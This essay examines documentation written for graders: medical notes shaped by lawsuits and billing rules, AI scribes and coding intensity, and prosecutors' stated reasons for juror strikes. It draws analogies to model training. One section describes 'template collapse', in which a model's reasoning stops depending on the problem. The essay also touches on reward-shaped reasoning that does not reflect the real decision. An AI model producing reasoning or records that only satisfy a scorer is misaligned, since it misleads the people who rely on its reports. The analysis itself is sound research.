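The maxim overstates the law. *Popliteal Artery Injuries in Orthopedic Knee Surgery* (2026) explains that in Italy a missing entry does not automatically prove that a doctor omitted something, although an incomplete record can count against the doctor when it makes the cause of an injury impossible to reconstruct. The maxim is also inaccurate as a description of care. *Diagnostic Errors*, from the malpractice insurer TMLT, describes a patient who lost a leg and sued two clinicians. The patient testified that both had checked the pulses in that leg, but the physician had not recorded doing so. The defence experts thought the care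 was acceptable but that the incomplete notes made the case harder to defend. The case was settled.

The maxim has some support as practical advice. *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* (Ghaith, Moore and colleagues, 2022) reports that documentation plays a role in 10–20% of American malpractice suits, and that the most common problem in those suits is missing documentation. One doctor told a patient with signs of a blood clot to go to an emergency department but did not write this down. The patient went home and died, and the doctor settled for $2 million because there was no evidence of the advice.

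Doctors can guard against such claims with stock sentences inserted by a template or a few keystrokes. Typical examples are "Risks, benefits and alternatives discussed" and "All other systems reviewed and negative". Either may be true, but the wording doesn't show how thorough the discussion or review was, or whether it happened at all. Some stock phrases do not even imply that the doctor did a specific test. "Respirations unlabored" is one example, whereas "lungs clear to auscultation" implies the use of a stethoscope, as *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* points out.

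Standard wording also protects doctors less than they might expect. Ghaith and colleagues describe a case in which emergency doctors wanted to transfer a child with abdominal pain to a children's hospital. The mother preferred to drive there and signed a form saying she was leaving against medical advice. She stopped at home for several hours, and the child died of a ruptured appendix. The chart contained the signed form but no account of what the doctor had told her about the danger, and the court found the doctor partly liable. A note of the conversation would have been better evidence, partly because it could not have been copied from another patient's chart.

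Stock text can even damage a defence. Ghaith and colleagues give the example of a template that records "moves all 4 extremities" for a patient with an amputation. The mistake may not have affected care, but a lawyer can use it to persuade a jury that the doctor was careless about everything else. These cases come from a search for lawsuits that involved documentation, so they show how a chart can fail in court but not how often stock text helps the defence, perhaps by discouraging a lawyer from suing.

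### How far fear of litigation shapes notes

*Defensive healthcare practice* (Lorenc, Khouja and colleagues, 2024), a review of 17 interview-based and similar studies from several countries, is the best summary of clinicians' own accounts. Clinicians mentioned extra documentation more often than any other change in practice, including unnecessary tests or treatments. One participant described writing "screeds and screeds to cover yourself". Danish family doctors gave the example of long lists of negative findings, meaning symptoms and signs that the patient did not have.

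The clinicians' fear was usually vague. Relatively few mentioned a lawsuit or complaint against them, and stories about colleagues may have mattered more. Some denied that fear influenced them at all. The Danish doctors also blamed government demands for paperwork to assess quality, so doctors may write even an obviously defensive list for several readers. Ten of the 17 studies concerned childbirth, where the risk of litigation is unusually prominent, and only one came from the United States.

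Surveys of larger groups show the same pattern. In *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, a 2026 survey of emergency physicians in Türkiye, more than four-fifths said that worry about malpractice influenced their record-keeping. Nurses in Turkish private hospitals, surveyed for *Defensive Nursing Practices Among Nurses Working in Private Hospitals* (2026), also frequently reported keeping more detailed records. But they also reported explaining procedures more thoroughly and spending more time with patients, so some nurses' longer notes may describe additional care.

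All of this evidence relies on clinicians' accounts of their own motives. It makes a strong case that many of them write more because they expect a hostile reader, but it can't show how much of a typical note they would otherwise leave out. To measure that, researchers would need to compare similar notes before and after a change in liability law, or across places with different laws.

### Marking, restricting and shortening

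The least disruptive remedy is to show readers which text is new. Several clinicians whom Corby and colleagues interviewed wanted this, and suggested a different typeface for copied passages or a required credit to the original author. Healthcare Innovation's *Clinicians Copy and Paste About Half of Text in EHR Progress Notes* (2017) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also supports making copied text identifiable and its source available. This information often exists already. According to Healthcare IT News' *EHRs are overflowing with copy-and-paste records, JAMA study shows*, the system in the Wang study logged the source of every character but hid this information by default.

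Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a prototype that highlighted new information saved clinicians time reading notes. Their own program looks for new information that is clinically relevant, which is harder than finding new words. It found 87% of the statements that human annotators had identified, but only 62% of the statements it flagged were correct. The annotators agreed with each other only 68% of the time. Marking also has a more basic limit, because it shows where a statement came from but readers still have to find out whether it is still true. In the invented chart, marking would show that the kidney entry dated from Monday, which should at least prompt someone to check.

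Hospitals can also restrict copying. Grattan and colleagues cite evidence that a ban reduced readmissions, but they conclude that bans have not been a lasting solution. MDedge reports that some hospitals disabled copying and doctors found ways around it. Steinkamp and colleagues warn that a ban without other changes would scatter information across more notes. They prefer a single shared document that clinicians update in place, with a history of every change. Some health systems have built such records, but few use them.

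A partial restriction may be easier to maintain. The Society of Hospital Medicine's *Reducing Copy and Paste in Progress Notes* describes a template from a Johns Hopkins hospital that carries forward only the assessment and plan, and prompts the doctor to edit them. The sections for the patient's account and the examination start blank every day, which should keep yesterday's findings out of today's examination. But the assessment and plan contained 86% of the errors that Grattan and colleagues found, so the template's effect on errors depends largely on whether doctors respond to the prompt.

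Shorter templates have the best measured results. Four American university hospitals gave their trainees lectures on note-writing and a template that imported less data automatically. Doctors compared about 200 notes from before the change with about 200 from after it:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 361 lines | 265 lines |
| Average time of signing | 3:27 pm | 2:10 pm |
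| Notes with only the relevant test results | 29% | 63% |
| General impression, from 1 to 3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The earlier signing time is useful in itself, because Payne et al. found that colleagues read notes more often when the author signed them before noon. However, the trainees did not copy significantly less from other doctors' notes. They also had several more months of experience by the second sample, and the doctors who rated the notes knew which sample each came from. Within the second sample, notes written with the template were still shorter and better rated than those written without it, although more conscientious trainees may have been more likely to use it.

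The template included a statement that the doctor had reviewed all the day's test results, followed by a space for the important ones. That statement is also stock text, so only what the doctor types in the space gives a reader evidence of the review. Templates can also lengthen notes. In the Portland unit, residents wrote longer notes, with a larger share of templated text, on days when they had more notes to write. Grattan and colleagues suggest that the four-hospital project succeeded because its designers deliberately limited automatic text and trained the people who used it.

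### Text that stays the same when the case changes

Copied entries and stock sentences stay the same when the patient's condition changes or the note is about a different patient. Researchers can look for the same pattern in models. *RAGEN-2* describes a version called template collapse, in which a model's reasoning varies between attempts at one problem but hardly depends on which problem it is.

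Developers often monitor the variety of a model's text during training, and this measure can miss the failure. If X is the problem and Z the reasoning, total variety divides into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z | X) measures how much the reasoning varies across attempts at the same problem, and I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning reveals about which problem produced it. A model that uses the same ten openings interchangeably for every problem has high H(Z | X) but zero I(X; Z).

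To estimate the second part, the researchers calculate the model's probability of producing a piece of reasoning after each problem in a batch. If the reasoning depends on its problem, that probability should usually be highest after the problem it was written for. With 64 problems, reasoning that ignored them would match the right one only 1.6% of the time. In training on puzzles and other tasks, the matching rate declined before the success rate did. Across training runs, a related measure correlated with success at 0.39, while the measures of variety correlated slightly negatively.

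The proposed cause of template collapse is that parts of the training objective apply equally to every problem and gradually erase the differences in the model's reasoning between problems. These parts keep the model's text varied and the model close to its starting point, and they still act when its attempts at a problem earn such similar rewards that it learns little from them. Dropping the problems with the least variation in reward raised one small model's best success rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points across four tasks. Because the proposed cause doesn't involve scoring the text, a developer who finds template collapse can't assume that such scoring produced it. The same is true of copied text in a chart.

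The matching test would also miss some problems in charts. In the invented example, Wednesday's note is easy to match to the right patient because it mentions her pneumonia and her tablets, but its kidney entry would fit Monday equally well. Similarly, a model's reasoning may repeat enough names and numbers from a problem to identify it but not use the one detail that should decide the answer. To detect this, researchers have to change that detail and see whether the relevant part of the reasoning changes too. They have to choose a detail that matters, because some text, such as a penicillin allergy, should stay the same on all three days.

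## Medical notes written to satisfy payment rules

The effect of scoring medical records is easier to see in American payment rules than in copied and defensive text, which has too many causes to isolate it. For about 25 years, the fee for an office visit depended partly on how many items of history and examination the doctor wrote down. In January 2021 those items stopped counting toward the fee, while most other reasons for writing notes stayed the same.

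### How one more detail could raise the fee

US doctors bill most office visits at one of five levels, and the fee rises with the level. Guidelines from 1995 and 1997 tied the level to what the note recorded about the patient's history, the physical examination and the complexity of the medical decision. CMS, the federal agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme for older and disabled people, let doctors use either version. For a patient the practice already knew, doctors could bill the highest level that at least two of the three components reached.

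The rules counted items within the history. One part covered details of the current complaint, such as its location, duration and severity. According to AAPC, a professional body for medical coders, one to three details made this part "brief" and four or more made it "extended". Another part, the review of systems, covered questions about symptoms in up to 14 areas of the body. The patient's past medical, family and social history could also count.

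In an invented example, a man with diabetes sees his usual doctor about a painful knee. The doctor changes his diabetes medicine and prescribes something for the pain, which makes the decision moderately complex. The doctor writes in the note that the pain is in the right knee, began two weeks ago and rates 6 out of 10.

| Component | What the doctor records | Level reached | Level after adding "worse on stairs" |
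|---|---|---|---|
| History | Three details of the pain, symptoms in two body systems, one item of past history | 3 | 4 |
| Examination | Limited examination of two systems | 3 | 3 |
| Decision | Moderate complexity | 4 | 4 |
| Whole visit | Highest level that two components reach | 3 | 4 |

Adding three words to the note moves the visit up a billing level, even though the doctor has made the same decision for the same patient. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* gives $10 to $40 as an example of the difference in fees between codes. That is a small amount for one visit, but a busy practice bills thousands of visits a year.

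A good doctor might ask whether the pain is worse on stairs, and it may be. But the payer saw only the note, so a doctor who asked and didn't write down the answer could earn less than one who wrote it down without asking. A doctor could also reach level 4 on history and examination alone, even if the medical decision was simpler than that level called for, although Medicare also required the work to be medically necessary.

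Some of the criteria were too vague to grade consistently. Under the 1995 version, two neighbouring grades of examination both covered two to seven body systems, but the higher grade required an "extended" examination of the affected system, which CMS didn't define. The Hospitalist's *Determining Levels of Exam* says that this made audits of the higher grade arbitrary. The 1997 version instead based the grade on a count of specific items. Ohio BWC's *E&M Services 1995 vs 1997 Guidelines* (2005), from the state's workers' compensation bureau, lists one to five items for the simplest examination. Auditors can check a count more easily, but it is also easier to build into a template.

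### What emergency doctors did and what they charted

*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, by Berdahl and colleagues, reports a study of doctors training in emergency medicine at two teaching hospitals between 2016 and 2018. Observers followed the doctors and compared what they did with what they wrote in their notes. Emergency departments kept the old counting rules until January 2023, according to *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department*, so these doctors worked under them throughout the study.

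The doctors believed they were taking part in a time-and-motion study. Twelve agreed to join, and three withdrew when they learned the real purpose, citing privacy. That left nine doctors and 180 patient visits, 20 for each doctor.

For the review of systems, a researcher listened to a recording of the visit and marked every symptom that the doctor asked about or the patient mentioned. For the examination, a trained observer in the room ticked off each step on a checklist. The people who extracted claims from the notes did not see this evidence. When a symptom could belong to more than one body system, the researchers favored the doctor by choosing the reading that gave the highest count for the conversation and the lowest count for the note.

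| Part of the note | Body systems recorded | Confirmed by observation | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of systems | 1,961 | 755 | 38.5% |
| Review of systems, ignoring "all others negative" | 1,304 | 707 | 54.2% |
| Physical examination | 1,429 | 760 | 53.2% |

The lowest figure depends on how one reads a stock sentence. In 97 of 177 notes, the doctor wrote that all other systems were negative, and the researchers treated this as a claim to have covered all 14. Doctors who used the sentence had typically discussed five systems with the patient, compared with four for those who listed every system individually, so it was not a sign of less thorough questioning.

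The examination figure leaves out another 272 systems that the notes covered only in phrases such as "respirations unlabored", which observers could not check.

*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* also checked whether the unconfirmed examinations were relevant to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, observers could not confirm 3 of 55 recorded examinations of that region (5%), compared with 27 of 33 recorded examinations of the ears, nose and throat (82%). Among patients with chest pain or breathlessness, they could not confirm 11% of recorded heart and lung examinations, compared with 85% of ear, nose and throat examinations.

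Doctors therefore seem to have done most of the examinations their decisions required, and the unsupported text was concentrated where the clinical stakes were low. The outcome reward similarly protects the steps in a chain of thought that the answer depends on. A reader could still be misled, because the note records the unexamined ears in the same way as the examined abdomen.

These percentages do not measure how often doctors fabricated findings. Most of the observers were undergraduates, who might have missed a quick or subtle step, and doctors sometimes saw patients when no observer was with them. The researchers used the final note, which a senior doctor had also signed, and some of its content could have come from that doctor's own examination. The study covered only nine doctors from one training programme, so the figures may not apply elsewhere.

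The study also can't show that payment caused the discrepancies. The researchers did not collect billing codes, and they had no comparison group whose pay didn't depend on the count. Templates and fear of lawsuits could produce the same text. The researchers chose two hospitals partly to see whether different billing pressures led to different accuracy, but each doctor behaved much the same at both. Doctors may keep the same charting habits wherever they work, and such habits would be hard to change by changing a rule.

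### Diagnoses that raise payment all year

Under visit levels, payment depends on how a single visit is described. In Medicare Advantage, where private plans cover more than half of Medicare's members, payment depends on members' recorded diagnoses. The government pays a plan a fixed monthly amount for each member, and pays more for members who are likely to need expensive care. Without this risk adjustment, plans would have good reason to avoid sick people.

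Suppose a plan receives $1,000 a month for a member with an average risk score of 1.0. If a newly recorded diagnosis adds 0.3 to the score, the plan receives an extra $300 a month, or $3,600 a year. These invented figures show why a diagnosis can be worth far more than an extra detail about a knee.

The economists Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton estimated in *Upcoding* (2020) that people in private Medicare plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare, where diagnoses do not affect most payments to doctors. They looked at how a county's average score changed as more of its residents joined private plans, because directly comparing people in private plans with people in traditional Medicare could not rule out that one group was sicker. If a tenth of residents switch and the county's average score rises by 1%, the switch has raised those residents'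 scores by about 10%, because the county's population is no sicker than before.

The estimate measures the effect of the incentive, not the number of false diagnoses. Doctors in traditional Medicare have little financial reason to list every long-term condition, so their records probably leave out some real ones. Part of the gap could therefore come from more complete recording.

The case against Kaiser Permanente, a large California health insurer and care provider, concerned diagnoses that the government considered invalid. Medicare requires a face-to-face visit to support each diagnosis. For an outpatient visit, the condition must also have required or affected the patient's care at that visit. The Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* gives the government's account of events from 2009 to 2018.

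According to this account, Kaiser searched patients' past records for diagnoses it had not yet submitted for payment. It then sent doctors "queries" urging them to add these diagnoses to the notes of earlier visits, often months and sometimes more than a year afterward. The government alleged that many of the added diagnoses had nothing to do with the visit. Kaiser allegedly set targets for individual doctors and facilities, singled out those who fell short and linked bonuses to the results. The government also said that Kaiser's own doctors had raised concerns and that its compliance office had found improper additions.

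In a settlement the government announced in January 2026, Kaiser affiliates agreed to pay $556 million. Of that, $95 million goes to the two former employees who had brought whistleblower suits. No court decided whether Kaiser was liable. KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente To Pay $556 Million in Record Medicare Advantage Fraud Settlement* reports that Kaiser admitted no wrongdoing. The company called the case a dispute over how to interpret Medicare's billing requirements and said it had settled to avoid the delay, uncertainty and cost of litigation.

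If the allegations are accurate, these additions differ from ordinary padding in their timing. A diagnosis that a doctor first considers a year after a visit cannot have influenced the care at that visit, even if the patient has the disease. The chart may then describe the patient's health accurately but misrepresent how the doctor made decisions. A late correction can also be honest, for example when a doctor treated a patient's kidney disease but forgot to list it, so the date alone does not show whether an addition is honest.

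In August 2026, a Florida provider group agreed to pay $541.5 million over allegations of invalid diagnosis codes similar to those against Kaiser (Sidley, *DOJ Continues Medicare Advantage Enforcement Focus with $541.5 Million Settlement*, 2026). Such settlements suggest that the incentive is strong, but they can't show how common the practice is among plans that nobody has sued.

### What happened when the count ended

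Since January 2021, doctors have chosen the billing level of an office visit by the complexity of the decision or by the total time they spent on the visit. They still take a history and examine the patient where appropriate, but how much they record of either no longer affects the level. The equivalent change to the formula for training rewards would set the weights for the history and the examination to zero and keep the weight for the description of the decision.

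The invented visit for knee pain would now qualify for level 4 without the detail about stairs, because the decision alone is complex enough. Billed levels could therefore rise even if doctors treated the same patients and wrote the same notes.

Billed levels rose at once. Nate Apathy and colleagues compared the last four months of 2020 with the first four months of 2021 for more than 300,000 clinicians who used Epic, the largest US electronic records system. Healio's *Billing code updates intended to reduce EHR time* (2022) reports that level 3 visits fell by 2.4 percentage points to 38.5% of the total, while level 4 visits rose by 0.9 points to 40.9% and level 5 visits by 1.9 points to 10.1%.

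Some specialties changed much more. In an article for Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Apathy reports that the share of dermatologists' visits billed at level 4 rose from 22% to 34%. This is probably because a dermatologist can make a fairly complex decision about a rash without examining many other parts of the body. The old count would have kept such visits at a lower level.

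Over the same period, the average note grew slightly, by about 24 characters. Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues (2023) studied 1.7 billion outpatient notes over a longer period in *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain ‘Bloated’*. The average length rose 8.1%, from 4,628 characters in May 2020 to 5,002 in April 2023, while the time clinicians spent writing each note fell from 5.4 to 4.8 minutes.

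Most of that saving may have had other causes. In *Physician Electronic Health Record Use After Changes*, Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2023) studied 18,392 physicians who used a rival record system, Cerner. Documentation time was already falling slightly before the reform. A year after the first measurements, it was 7 to 16 seconds lower per visit, depending on the specialty, which was less than the 19 seconds CMS had predicted.

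None of these studies had a comparison group of similar office doctors who stayed under the old rules. The pandemic was also changing the kinds of visits doctors had. But the samples were big enough to reveal a large, quick reduction in text, and they showed none.

#### Less effort on the counted sections

The content of notes can change even if their average length doesn't. Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2025), in *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes*, surveyed 87 primary care doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, which had trained its staff in the new rules. 84% said they now spent less time and effort on the review of systems, and 41% said the same of the history of the complaint and the examination.

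For the assessment and plan, where the doctor explains the diagnosis and treatment, only 5% reported less effort and 27% reported more. The researchers used this section as a comparison because the reform did not target it, but payers now look there for evidence of a complex decision. Some of the extra effort may have gone into better clinical explanation and some into meeting the remaining scoring criteria, but the survey can't separate the two.

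The doctors rated their own documentation on a scale from 1 (written mainly for billing) to 10 (written mainly for patient care), and the average rose from 5.7 to 6.3. Their logged writing time fell only slightly, from 31.6 to 30.4 minutes per visit, and the doctors who reported saving the most time were not the ones whose logged time had fallen most. They may have found the work less tiresome without finishing it faster, or reported what they expected the reform to do.

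#### Why the old text stayed

Templates let doctors include unnecessary text with almost no effort. Once a doctor has built a template with a full review of systems, keeping that section takes no work, while removing it means editing the template and deciding what is safe to leave out. *I had not time to make it shorter*, an analysis of physicians' notes from the first five months of 2021, supports this explanation. The physicians who shortened their notes did so mainly by cutting copied text, by an average of 19%, and templated text, by 17%.

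*Effect of an Electronic Health Record-Based Intervention on Documentation Practices* reports that average note length did not change significantly in one academic medical center's primary care clinics after the center introduced shorter templates designed for the new rules. The center also wrote training materials and sent clinicians up to six reminders to complete an online course. Of the reasons doctors gave for not using the main template, 45% were a preference for their own and 20% were not knowing the new one existed. Doctors who used the new templates shortened their notes more than the others did, but they had chosen to use them and may have been keener to write less.

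Misunderstanding also leads clinicians to keep following old rules. For *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, Lee, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 clinicians and spent about 100 hours observing emergency surgery teams at one hospital. One surgeon had designed the standard progress note to include a certain number of examined body systems. The surgeon said the skin had to be listed separately, "otherwise it doesn't count". The fieldwork began in September 2024, more than a year after the number of systems examined had stopped affecting payment for hospital visits as well.

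Another surgeon in the same study doubted that payers required certain details of an operation, but said the hospital's coders were convinced of it and sent messages asking for the details. A doctor in this position writes to satisfy the coder's understanding of the rule. The payer can change its rule on a particular date, but every coder, template and trainer that passes it on has to change too.

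A hospital can shorten notes by changing the template for everyone. EB Medicine describes a large health system that redesigned its emergency template when the count ended for emergency visits in January 2023. It replaced patients' medical and family histories, laboratory results and imaging results with links, and made other sections optional. Six months later, the average note was 872 words shorter, but doctors spent as much time writing as before. The new rule made these cuts safe for billing, but the redesigned template probably accounted for most of the reduction.

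The reform is therefore a weak test of whether the old count had lengthened notes, because removing a reward for text does not create a reward for deleting it. The same problem could arise in training if a developer set λ to zero after a model had learned a stock phrase from a style score. Training would then not penalize the phrase unless the phrase also affected the answer. Testing the style score's effect would still require a baseline model trained without it.

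### AI tools that write the note

AI scribes record the conversation between doctor and patient and draft a note from it. Some also suggest billing codes. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding*, published by the US Government Accountability Office in July 2026, cites surveys in which the share of clinicians using AI for documentation or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

Such a tool could raise a doctor's income in several ways, with different effects on the accuracy of the record. If the doctor of the man with the painful knee also discusses his failing kidneys and changes a drug because of them, but forgets to mention this in the note, a scribe that includes it makes the record more accurate and may raise the payment. The payment may also rise if the man mentions in passing that he was depressed years ago and the scribe wrongly lists depression as a current condition. The doctor might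 also use the time saved to see another patient, which raises income without changing any note.

The best estimate of the total effect comes from *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* by Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), who studied 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians at UCSF between January 2023 and April 2025. They compared changes in billing for the 698 physicians who adopted an AI scribe with changes over the same weeks for those who did not. They measured billing in relative value units (RVUs), which Medicare converts into dollars.

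Adopters billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit and 1.81 more per week. The researchers valued the weekly gain at $3,044 per physician per year, which implies about $32 per RVU and so about $1.30 per visit. With a gap of $10 to $40 between levels, moving between one visit in 8 and one in 31 up a level would produce that gain.

Adopters also saw 0.80 more patients per week. If each extra visit brought in about 2.3 RVUs, the extra visits would account for the whole weekly gain. The 95% confidence interval for the number of extra visits is wide, from 0.05 to 1.56, so this calculation can't show exactly how much of the gain came from them. But it suggests that the weekly income figure is a poor measure of inflated coding.

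Physicians chose whether to use the tool, and those who expected to benefit may have been the first to try it. Holmgren and colleagues also can't tell whether the gain per visit reflects additional services, more accurate coding or upcoding, which means billing for more than the visit justified. Insurers did not reject more of the adopters' claims, but this is only weak evidence against upcoding, because insurers usually judge a claim by its codes and its note, and a scribe may be very good at writing notes that support the codes.

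Other reports give larger increases but used weaker study designs. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) collects several. Riverside Health in Virginia reported an 11% rise in physician work relative value units (RVUs) and a 14% rise in recorded diagnoses that affect risk adjustment, in an analysis published by the scribe's vendor. At Texas Oncology, the average number of diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. Dai and colleagues stress that such increases often reflect real details that busy clinicians used to omit.

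Trilliant Health, a data company, examined six health systems that had announced that they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose in all six, by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by more for new ones. At one system, the share for new patients rose from 60.5% to 80.0%. Trilliant Health thinks more complete documentation is a more likely explanation than fraud. But the study has no comparison group of systems without scribes, and the period includes the 2021 reform, which raised billed levels by itself. AI scribes were also not widely used for most of the period, so the figures are weak evidence on whether they raise billing.

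Insurers and hospitals, which both have a financial interest, disagree about whether AI-assisted coding is raising health spending. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* reports an estimate from Blue Health Intelligence, a data firm linked to the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, that more aggressive coding with AI has added about $2.3 billion. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls such claims unsubstantiated and points to other causes, including an ageing population. The two sides may agree more in private. Caroline Pearson, who heads the Peterson Health Technology Institute, told Advisory Board (2026) that investors, insurers and providers had all privately accepted that scribes increase coding intensity.

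Both honest and inflated notes can raise coding intensity, so agreement that it is higher would not settle the dispute. Clinicians who use AI scribes are at least aware that payers read their notes. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, a 2026 analysis of clinicians' comments, found that many valued the scribes for complete notes, help with coding, and wording that meets payment requirements. Several said the tools did not help them see more patients.

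To tell whether scribes make notes more complete or inflate them, researchers would need to compare notes with visits, as Berdahl and colleagues did. They could compare visits to the same doctors with and without a scribe, counting both omissions from the notes and recorded items that never happened. If scribes mainly fix omissions, omissions should fall and false entries should not rise. A study of billed levels alone could not tell these changes apart. The recordings that scribes make could help, and Dai and colleagues recommend random audits that compare the audio with the signed note. Audio would be less useful for checking silent examinations, which Berdahl's observers had to be in the room to see.

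Insurers are already acting without such a study. In October 2025, Cigna began automatically lowering many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. In Medicare Advantage, the government already reduces payments to all plans to offset heavy coding, and Dai and colleagues expect larger reductions if AI speeds it up. A general reduction also lowers payments to doctors and plans that have not inflated anything, which gives them more reason to record every item that might count toward payment.

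## Reasons and files that lawyers write for reviewers

American prosecutors sometimes have to explain a decision within minutes of making it. Before a jury trial, each side may reject a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason. These rejections are called peremptory strikes. If the defence objects that a prosecutor's strike was based on race, the judge can require the prosecutor to explain it.

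The judge is then the grader. Unlike an insurer reading a chart, the judge was in the room and can ask questions. But the prosecutor has already decided, like the people in Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger's experiment who committed themselves before they wrote.

### The duty to give a neutral reason

The duty comes from *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986). At a black man's trial for burglary, the prosecutor struck all four black people in the jury pool, which left an all-white jury. The trial judge said the parties could "strike anybody they want to". Many courts then expected a defendant to prove that prosecutors had struck black jurors in case after case. The U.S. Supreme Court called this "a crippling burden of proof" and replaced it with a test that defendants can meet using evidence from their own trial alone.

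The test has three steps. The defence first points to facts that suggest a racial motive, such as a run of strikes against black jurors. The prosecutor must then give a race-neutral reason. Finally, the judge decides whether the strike was discriminatory.

The Court foresaw that prosecutors might give empty answers, so it ruled that they can't simply deny a racial motive or claim good faith. The explanation has to relate to the particular case, but it need not be strong enough to disqualify the juror. In *Johnson v. California* (2005), the Court added that even a frivolous or nonsensical reason is enough to reach the third step. The outcome therefore depends largely on how carefully the judge examines the reason there.

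Some judges hardly examine the reasons lawyers give for striking jurors. At a murder trial in Mississippi, a prosecutor struck four of the five black potential jurors. The prosecutor's reasons were that one had come back to court 15 minutes late, two had brothers convicted of violent offences, and the fourth was young, unmarried and a father, like the defendant. The judge declared each reason race-neutral and moved on. In *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that the judge had left out the third step, which is to decide whether each stated reason was the actual one. The judge had checked only whether each reason was of a permitted type. The majority did not decide that the reasons were false.

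Courts have also accepted some odd reasons for striking jurors. According to Law360, the Berkeley report *Whitewashing the Jury Box* found that California prosecutors had successfully defended strikes by citing reasons such as a black juror's dreadlocks and a Latino juror's large earrings. An association of prosecutors objected that the report drew only on appeals, which leave out most jury selections. That is a fair objection to any estimate of how common such reasons are, but the cases still show what a court would accept.

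### When the prosecutors' notes came to light

Judges rarely see evidence that could contradict a prosecutor's stated motive for striking a juror, but they did in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Foster v. Chatman* (2016). Timothy Foster, a black man, confessed to killing a white woman in Georgia. At his trial in 1987, months after the *Batson* decision, prosecutors struck all four black people left in the jury pool. The trial judge accepted the prosecutors' reasons for the strikes, and the jury sentenced Foster to death.

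Foster's lawyers later used Georgia's open-records law to obtain 103 pages of the prosecution's file. On lists of potential jurors, someone had highlighted the black people's names in green. On several questionnaires, someone had circled the juror's race. A prosecutor had written a list headed "definite NO's", and the first five names on it were the five black people who had qualified for the jury. The judge excused one of them before the strikes began.

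The prosecutor had given the trial court eleven reasons for striking one of the five, Marilyn Garrett. According to a written account of three single-spaced pages, the prosecution had considered keeping her and decided against it only that morning, when the excused juror's departure freed a strike. The "definite NO's" list contradicted this account. The prosecutor also said that the defence had not asked Garrett about insanity or alcohol, and had asked little about publicity. The transcript records two questions on insanity, four on alcohol and five on publicity.

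The prosecutor gave eight reasons for striking another black juror, Eddie Hood, and the main one changed. At first, "the only thing" that concerned the prosecutor was that Hood had a son about the defendant's age. At a later hearing, the "bottom line" was that Hood belonged to the Church of Christ, whose members were supposedly reluctant to vote for death. The prosecutor said that the court had already removed three members of that church for opposing the death penalty. In fact, one was pregnant, one had already decided that Foster was guilty, and one had given answers too unclear to interpret. A note in the file recorded that the church left views on the death penalty to each member, and then read "NO. NO Black Church."

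The Court concluded that race had substantially motivated both strikes. Georgia argued that the prosecutors had collected details about black jurors so that they could defend their strikes under the new *Batson* rule, which would make the notes a file prepared for a reviewer. The Court did not believe this explanation, partly because the state had not raised it before in nearly 30 years of litigation.

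Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the reasons for striking Garrett seemed "reasonable enough" on their face. Anyone grading the text alone might have accepted them, as the Georgia courts did. The number of reasons may have helped, since eleven look more convincing than one, even though the prosecutor needed only a sentence for each.

This case doesn't show how often such things happen. Foster's lawyer, Stephen Bright, told the ABA Journal that it was "one of those serendipitous cases" in which the defence obtained the notes (*Juror strikes in capital murder case were based on race, SCOTUS rules*). Work-product protection usually keeps lawyers' preparatory notes from the other side.

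### False, irrelevant and sound reasons

In law, a pretext is a reason that hides the real motive. The Foster trial shows that such a reason can be true or false.

| Kind of reason | Definition | Example from the Foster trial |
|---|---|---|
| False | The stated fact is wrong | The defence did not ask Garrett about alcohol |
| True but irrelevant | The stated fact is right, but it did not produce the decision or does not matter to the case | Garrett was divorced, though the prosecution accepted three divorced white jurors |
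| Sound | The stated fact is right, matters to the case and produced the decision | A white woman on the "definite NO's" list could not say positively that she could impose a death sentence |

The last example is an inference, because the list gives no reasons next to the names. The inference is probably right, since the prosecution was seeking a death sentence and the woman had told the court about her doubts.

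A transcript can expose a false reason, but a true and irrelevant one is harder to catch because checking the fact only confirms it. A record must be faithful to contain a sound reason, but faithfulness isn't enough. For example, a prosecutor who admitted striking a juror for being black would be giving a faithful account of an unlawful decision.

### A training sheet of acceptable reasons

In 1995, prosecutors at Top Gun II, a training course run by the North Carolina Conference of District Attorneys, received a one-page sheet headed "Batson Justifications: Articulating Juror Negatives". It listed ten kinds of reason for striking a juror, including inappropriate dress, physical appearance, age, attitude, body language, one-word answers and an undisclosed criminal record. The Appeal's *Did Prosecutors Use a ‘Cheat Sheet’ to Strike Black Jurors* reports that the sheet came with interpretations,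 such as that clothes might signal a "lack of respect for the system" and a lack of eye contact an "air of defiance".

One of those prosecutors, Rob Lang, selected the jury for Russell Tucker's murder trial in early 1996. The all-white jury sentenced Tucker, who is black, to death. In 2012, lawyers for another death-row prisoner gained access to Lang's files on the case, and the sheet came to light. Tucker's lawyers argued that Lang had borrowed from it in court. Lang had said that one black juror, Thomas Smalls, did not make eye contact and that his body language was "absolutely horrible".

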